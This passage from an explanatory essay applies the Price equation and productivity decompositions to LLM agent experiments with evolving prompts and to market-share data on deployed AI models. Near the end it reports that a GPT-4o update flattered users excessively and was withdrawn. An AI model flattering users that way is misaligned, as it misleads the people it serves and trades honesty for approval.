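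The neutral condition keeps the rewriting but removes the advantage of success. The covariance between success and accuracy in the Price equation is then zero on average, so any consistent trend must come from the transmission term, the change between parent and offspring. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in this condition. The rise was not significant after correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.117; uncorrected p = 0.039), but ten runs are too few to rule out a real bias in transmission. If the bias was real, it may account for about half of the 57-point gain in the accuracy market.

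Pilgrim and colleagues compared the markets' final rounds with both round 1 and the neutral condition. Accuracy was higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041), and both accuracy and token use were lower in the token market (p = 0.005 and 0.002). They could not attribute the accuracy market's greater token use to selection (p = 0.212). The token market gives the stronger evidence because selection there moved both traits in the opposite direction from the neutral trend.

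*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment, without a neutral condition, in which 12 agents played a game where one player gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations. Cooperation and earnings rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose less reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o.

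As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that mutation bias might explain such changes. Claude may write more generous strategies after reading any strategy, whether or not the agent that used it did well. Keeping a random half of the agents instead of the richer half would test this. Vallinder and Hughes also told their agents that the best half would survive, so an agent could plan for survival. Pilgrim and colleagues' design rules out such planning.

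### The missing exact-copy condition

When an agent went bankrupt, Pilgrim and colleagues always gave its replacement a rewritten prompt. They did not run a market in which replacements received exact copies of successful agents' prompts, so their results do not separate the effect of selection among the first 20 prompts from the effect of new prompts. There are four possible experiments, with selection, new prompts, both or neither.

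| | Rewritten prompts | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Success decides who is replaced and copied** | The accuracy and token markets | Not run: would measure selection among the first 20 prompts |
| **Chance decides** | The neutral condition | Not run: would measure luck alone |

If prompts were copied exactly, average accuracy could not rise above that of the best founding prompt, except by luck on particular questions. If the accuracy market still reached 94%, selection among the founders could explain the whole gain. If it stopped at 70%, the other 24 points would have required new prompts. Lineage counts cannot distinguish these explanations, because a founder's descendants may fill the token market either because its prompt was unusually terse from the beginning or because a later rewrite made it terse.

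Exact copying might even do better over a short run, because rewriting can spoil a good prompt. Rewriting should do better later, once the best founder has spread and exact copying leaves no differences to select among. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their code and prompts, so other researchers could get a partial answer with little compute by testing each founding prompt on several hundred more problems.

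### What counts as a type

If a type is a set of weights, Pilgrim and colleagues' markets contained only one type from start to finish. Its accuracy still rose from 37% to 94% in one market and fell to 10% in another. The ceiling on selection among fixed models did not apply, because the model's score changed with its prompt. If a type is a set of weights plus a prompt, each population started with about 20 types and gained new ones throughout.

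The Price equation gives the same total change under either definition but divides it differently. With only one type, success cannot covary with anything, so the whole gain falls into the transmission term, as if the model itself had changed. Counting prompts as part of the type moves some of the gain into the covariance term, which then reflects selection among prompts.

The tournaments with closed lists also ranked pairs of models and prompts, so another prompt could have changed the order. When Huynh and colleagues told players that only their own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments in games with no risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of the populations that started with an aggressive majority became entirely aggressive under the standard prompt, compared with 65% when the prompt described a realistic scenario, such as a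 trade negotiation, instead of a game.

Memory can also make copies of one model behave differently. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), pricing agents that could see rivals' past prices and had instructions stressing profit kept prices high even when the cheapest seller won every customer. Two copies with different price histories may set different prices. Vallinder and Hughes count both the passing of ideas between agents and the step from an earlier model to a later one as forms of inheritance.

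Prompts can only bring out abilities that the weights support, so selection on prompts alone probably has a limit too, though it may be far above the best starting prompt. Tools can raise that limit. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had a tool for submitting answers but no calculator. With a calculator, an agent could have been accurate while using few tokens, and the token market might not have ruined its accuracy. A record of tokens by model would have shown none of this, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed every token in all 30 runs.

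## Market data on firms and on deployed AI models

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have only records of how much each seller sold. Economists have worked with such records for decades, because firms can also gain and lose market share without changing what they do.

### Markets in which nobody adapts

Armen Alchian's classic paper *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) challenged the usual assumption of his day that firms maximise profit. Alchian thought that firms can't know the future well enough to do so, since any decision may turn out in many different ways. He argued that an economist can still predict which firms will remain, because those that make a profit stay in business and the others run out of money.

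Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, although none of their drivers had a good reason for choosing it. If the petrol moved to another road, some stranded cars would start again, and the pattern of traffic would change without any driver changing route.

The travellers in Alchian's example are fixed types, and the prediction holds only if at least one of them happened to take the road with petrol. Surviving firms also need only do better than their actual competitors, and may still be far from the best possible. Alchian then allowed firms to experiment and to copy successful rivals. Firms copy imperfectly, and their mistakes occasionally turn out to be improvements. Only this part of his theory can produce a way of doing business that no firm had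 at the start.

### Splitting up productivity growth

Economists divide the growth of an industry's average productivity into parts to find out how much comes from firms improving and how much from better firms replacing worse ones. Suppose an industry starts with three firms, then one closes and another opens. The figures are invented, and each firm's share is its share of all hours worked.

| Firm | Output per hour, start | Output per hour, end | Share, start | Share, end |
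|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 8 | closed | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | not yet open | 13 | 0% | 20% |

Average output per hour rises from 10.8 to 13.4, a gain of 2.6. The most widely used method splits the gain into five terms.

| Term | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Within firms | Each surviving firm's old share × its gain in productivity | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.10 |
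| Share shifts | Each survivor's change in share × (its old productivity − the old average) | −0.1 × −0.8 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.40 |
| Cross term | Each survivor's change in share × its gain in productivity | −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.10 |
| Entry | New firm's share × (its productivity − the old average) | 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44 |
| Exit | Closed firm's old share × (the old average − its productivity) | 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56 |

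For surviving firms, this is close to the Price equation. Share shifts correspond to the covariance term, and changes within firms correspond to the transmission term. The last two terms cover firms present at only one of the two dates.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan applied the method to American manufacturing plants in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001). They measured productivity as output relative to labour, capital and materials combined. About half of its growth between 1977 and 1987 came from change within surviving plants, and about a quarter came from net entry (entry and exit combined). The cross term, which reflects plants that improved and grew at the same time, accounted for about a third. The share-shift term was negative, at about −8%, so plants that were more productive at the start did not, on the whole, gain share from the others.

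The result depends partly on measurement and on the period chosen. If a census overstates one plant's output, the plant seems to gain both share and productivity, which inflates the cross term. Net entry counts for more over ten years than over one, because a longer period gives more plants time to open and close, and gives the new ones time to improve.

In a 2006 study of American shops in the 1990s, by contrast, the same three economists found that nearly all growth in labour productivity came from new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. Many of the new shops belonged to large national chains. When a chain opens an efficient shop and closes an old one, the company improves, but this counts as entry and exit in data on shops. The same ambiguity arises when an AI company replaces one model with another.

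Giovanni Dosi, Daniele Moschella and colleagues compared manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015). Productivity growth came mostly from change within firms and much less from shifts between them. Competition sorted firms only weakly by productivity, which textbook models treat as decisive, and highly productive firms did not reliably outgrow the rest. A recent improvement in productivity predicted a firm's growth better than a high level did, but together the two explained only a modest part of the differences in growth between firms.

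One reason may be that the market rewards something other than productivity. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) measures physical output and price separately for American plants making eleven simple products, including ice, concrete and sugar. This was possible because the products vary little in quality. Most studies have only revenue, which combines output and price. An ice plant that makes 10% more ice per worker than its rivals but sells it 15% cheaper has about 6.5% less revenue per worker, so it would look less productive in revenue data.

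They found that plants survive if they are profitable, and that profitability depends on demand for a plant's product as well as on its efficiency. Differences in demand affected survival more than differences in physical efficiency did. New plants were at least as efficient as old ones but charged less, so studies that measured efficiency by revenue had understated how much new plants contribute to productivity growth. In Sober's terms, markets select for profitability, and efficiency helps a plant survive only by making it more profitable.

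### Records of AI use

Much of the public evidence on shares of AI use comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It publishes the number of tokens each model processes. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion of those tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. OpenRouter produced the study with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and was therefore describing its own customers.

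Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used three months of OpenRouter's daily counts to track what happened when new models came out. Demirer, Fradkin and two other economists (2025) extended this work in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, adding OpenRouter data for the rest of 2025 and records of what individual firms bought on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published under the same title in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, again reports frequent turnover among leading models.

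Models on OpenRouter turn over quickly. Over 2025, the number of models that had ever appeared there rose from 253 to 651, or about eight new ones a week. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all tokens. The same ten had accounted for about 30% in September and none in February, when they had not yet been released.

### What happens after a release

In Fradkin's data, use of a good new model jumped at once and settled within a few weeks, though it could keep growing slowly after that. Changes in the use of other models varied widely. The table combines his cases with later ones from Demirer and colleagues.

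| Release | What happened to other models |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024), on Azure | The share of firms using the two most popular models fell steeply |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google, February 2025) | No visible drop in tokens |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as many tokens as the new model gained; other companies' models barely moved |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, spring 2025) | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing, with no sudden break |
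| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic, May 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained but kept substantial use |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | No change in the other leading models' trends |

Demirer and colleagues describe releases such as Gemini 2.0 Flash as expanding the market. A model can lose share in an expanding market even if its own usage holds steady. Between January and April 2025, OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion, so a model that processed a steady billion tokens a day would have fallen from about 2% of that traffic to less than 0.4%.

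The Claude releases look more like replacement within a family. The same developers probably wanted Anthropic's best programming model and switched when a better one appeared. Customers chose between an existing model and one that Anthropic had just trained, so these cases are also evidence of new variation.

In the spring of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed more tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini scored higher on the Aider programming test and cost less. Gemini scored 72.9%, against 60.4% for Claude without its extended reasoning mode, and cost $1.25 per million tokens against $3. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that the tests missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular programming tools. The first would be selection on a property of the weights, and the other two would be causes at a higher level.

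### Who keeps an old model

Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first used a model and tracked how many kept using it. Most left quickly, but a few groups stayed. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using that model five months later. People who started later were less likely to stay. For GPT-4o mini, only the group that joined at its launch in July 2024 lasted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no lasting group.

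They call this the "Cinderella glass slipper" effect, and suggest that the first model to do some job well enough attracts customers who build their systems around it and then have little reason to move. Such lock-in would slow selection among existing models. But the retention curves don't establish the mechanism. People who adopt a model in its first weeks may be heavier users, with more work to send to every model. The measure also counts people as retained if they come back after a gap, and it doesn't track how much of their work went to other models in the meantime. Some DeepSeek users left and returned, which suggests they tried the alternatives.

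*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) in use side by side. One practical reason, according to the paper, is that a firm that has tested a version, adjusted its prompts and set its budget around it has a stable baseline that a nominally stronger successor might disrupt. The paper also notes that a single snapshot can't prove inertia. That would require following the same customers through a release and recording when each one switched.

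The Azure records come closest because they track firms. The share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. Most firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting. If so, many firms have tried other models but kept nearly all their work on the one they already used.

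### How shares respond to price

The two studies seem to disagree about how much price affects use. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that a model costing 10% less was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut raises use by about 12%.

The first figure compares different models. Better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, so the comparison hides most of the effect of price. The second compares companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, and is based on how demand shifts when those prices change. This isolates the response to price much better because model quality is the same across hosts. However, OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so the estimate partly reflects OpenRouter's routing software.

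The better estimate doesn't measure selection among models, because when one host cuts its price and takes customers from another host of the same model, the model's share stays the same. The estimate also doesn't show how many customers would leave Claude for a cheaper Gemini, which Demirer and colleagues could not measure well.

Prices of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, rarely change. In a typical week about 2% of them changed price, compared with more than 5% of open-weight models, and most closed models kept their launch price the whole time they were on sale. So the developer usually fixes a closed model's price as well as its weights at release, and the model's competitive position then changes mainly because other models arrive. Grok Code Fast 1 was a partial exception, as xAI made deals with programming apps, including one that offered the model free, and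 the model had a huge share within a week.

Open-weight models cost nearly 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet their share of tokens was about 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% by August, and fell back to 25% in December, after xAI's closed models became popular. Aubakirova and colleagues, whose data end about a week earlier, thought the share had reached an equilibrium of roughly 30%, which looks premature. As with ice and concrete, buyers pay for something that neither the price nor the measured quality captures, which may be reliability, privacy, customer support or reputation.

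### Splitting up the growth in capability

The same decomposition can work for AI models, with a capability score in place of productivity. Developers often sell a model as a dated snapshot, with fixed weights and a date in its name. A snapshot's score on a given test doesn't change, so the term for change within models and the cross term are both zero. Any rise in the usage-weighted average must come from shifts in share, entry or exit.

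Demirer and colleagues measured capability with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index runs from 0 to 1 in their data and covers models that processed 87% of the tokens. The median score, weighted by tokens processed, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year.

They did not split this gain into terms, and the published figures are not enough to do so. Some of it could have come from existing models. In December 2024, OpenAI had released o1, the first widely adopted model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.08 and GPT-4 scored 0.24. o1 improved on its predecessors by about as much, which puts it at around 0.40 or more. If every customer had moved to o1, the market would have come close to the following December's median without any new releases. But o1 was expensive, and customers chose other models.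 By that December, at least 60% of tokens went to models released after January.

The following invented market is consistent with those facts, except that it uses averages where the published figures are medians.

| Model | Score | Share, January | Share, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 30% | withdrawn |
| Q | 0.30 | 50% | 20% |
| R | 0.45 | 20% | 10% |
| S (new) | 0.50 | 0% | 40% |
| T (new) | 0.45 | 0% | 30% |

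The average rises from 0.30 to 0.44. Entry contributes 0.125 and P's exit contributes 0.03. The share-shift term is −0.015, because R, the best of the old models, lost customers to the new ones.

The negative term arises partly because the method compares every model with the old average. Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, argued that this overstates the contribution of entry when productivity is rising, and compared new firms with surviving ones instead. By their method, entry contributes 0.09, exit 0.043, and the survivors 0.007. The survivors' term is positive because R, the better survivor, rose from 29% to 33% of the traffic that stayed with the old models. Under either method, most of the gain comes from the new models.

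If P, Q and R had been the only models, the ceiling would have been R's score of 0.45.

The unit of analysis matters as much as it did for shops. Suppose one company makes both Q and S and moves its customers from one to the other. Much of the gain would count as improvement within the firm in a decomposition by company, but as entry in a decomposition by model. Both are valid, but a forecaster who finds that AI companies improve mostly from within shouldn't conclude that their frozen models do.

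### New models arrive before old contests finish

In 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in the lead in capability between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held the lead for about seven weeks. A frozen model's score doesn't improve, so each change required a new model or a new version of one. The count leaves out most new models, because the great majority never lead.

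December's ten leading models went from about 30% of tokens to 60% in roughly 13 weeks, so their combined tokens grew about 0.10 a week faster than everyone else's. At that rate, a model that started with 1% of the market would need about 48 weeks to reach half, long enough for the capability lead to change about seven times.

This comparison is rough. Some of the ten models may have come out during those 13 weeks, which would make their launches part of the measured growth, and Grok Code Fast 1, a free model, grew much faster. But the comparison suggests that a given set of models usually changes before competition within it is finished. As in the model of steady releases, the supply of new models then determines how fast usage shifts, and customers lag behind the releases.

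Customers use models that trail the best one partly because a cheap model from an earlier generation is good enough for many jobs, not only because they are slow to switch. In December 2025, when the best model scored above 0.7, the token at the 90th percentile went to a model scoring about 0.6. The average score was 0.51 for programming traffic and 0.32 for translation, where customers paid about $0.17 per million prompt tokens.

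Translation was the most concentrated use of AI models. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares in percentage points, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two models. So within a single task, one model can come close to the takeover that the replicator equation predicts, even if it isn't the most capable. Across all tasks, several models share the market because different tasks favour different models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that by late 2025 no open-weight model held more than about a quarter of open-weight tokens.

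### Shifts that the maker decides

A developer can also end the competition between models by withdrawing one. On 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

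GPT-4o's share in ChatGPT went to zero, came back, and went to zero again, and no change in the model's abilities explains any of these moves. The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of preference because free users could no longer pick GPT-4o and subscribers had to choose it instead of the default. Even so, 0.1% of a service with hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people, and they had kept choosing an old model for months after its successor arrived.

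Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a model from early 2024, on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its app and to developers who asked for access. In November 2025 Anthropic had promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It can therefore bring back a retired model at any time, which would restore earlier variation without creating new variants.

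Firms and AI models therefore disappear for different reasons. A firm that keeps losing money has to close, but a developer may withdraw a model that still has customers, because the same chips would earn more running its successor or because supporting many models is a burden. However, Demirer and colleagues noted that fewer models had disappeared from OpenRouter than one might expect, so a typical old model stays on sale while its share shrinks.

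Makers also influence a model's market share while it is on sale. *Dynamic Influence on Replicator Evolution for the Propagation of Competing Technologies* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2019) fits a replicator model to the market shares of Android phones and iPhones from 2009 to 2017. Each side's advantage in the replicator model depends on the makers' prices and research spending.

### What token counts leave out

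Token counts don't show why a model's share changed. Demirer and colleagues say the ideal experiment would give a new model to a random subset of customers. Instead, they compared the weeks before and after each release, which assumes nothing else affected usage at the same time. If one large app had started using OpenRouter in the week Gemini 2.0 Flash came out, its usage would have looked like an effect of the release. Offering a model free at launch creates the same problem, because the effect of the low price can't be separated from the effect of the new weights.

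The counts also miss most AI use. OpenRouter processed a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, while Microsoft reported that Azure processed 100 trillion in one quarter of that year. People who use ChatGPT directly don't appear in OpenRouter's data. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young software companies, which may switch models more readily than banks or hospitals, so its data may overstate how readily the market as a whole switches models.

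Models that people run on their own machines are even harder to count. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) scanned the internet for a year for publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a program for using AI models locally. At one point, the most common model it found was smollm2:135m, which has only 135 million weights, very few for a language model. Thousands of rarer models were also in use. From October 2025, a 2024 version of Ollama was among the most common versions found, so many owners were not updating their software. The study counted machines and days, not tokens, and publicly accessible machines may differ from the rest. It is still a useful check on OpenRouter's data, in which small models are losing share. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that total use of small models may have grown despite that loss.

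Names in the data also do not always correspond one-to-one with sets of weights. Companies sometimes test a model under a false name before its release, so one model can appear as two. OpenAI, for example, offered an early version of GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha". Hosts of the same open-weight model may also run it at different numerical precisions to save memory, so one name can cover several slightly different types.

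A developer can also change a model's weights and keep its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew the update within days. Anyone tracking "GPT-4o" by name would have seen one model with a steady share, although its behaviour had changed and then changed back.

Such updates introduce new types, but a decomposition by name counts them as change within models, which dated snapshots don't have. If a model with 20% of the market improved from 0.40 to 0.45 under the same name, the market average would rise by 0.01. A researcher who had tested the model only at its release would miss the gain.
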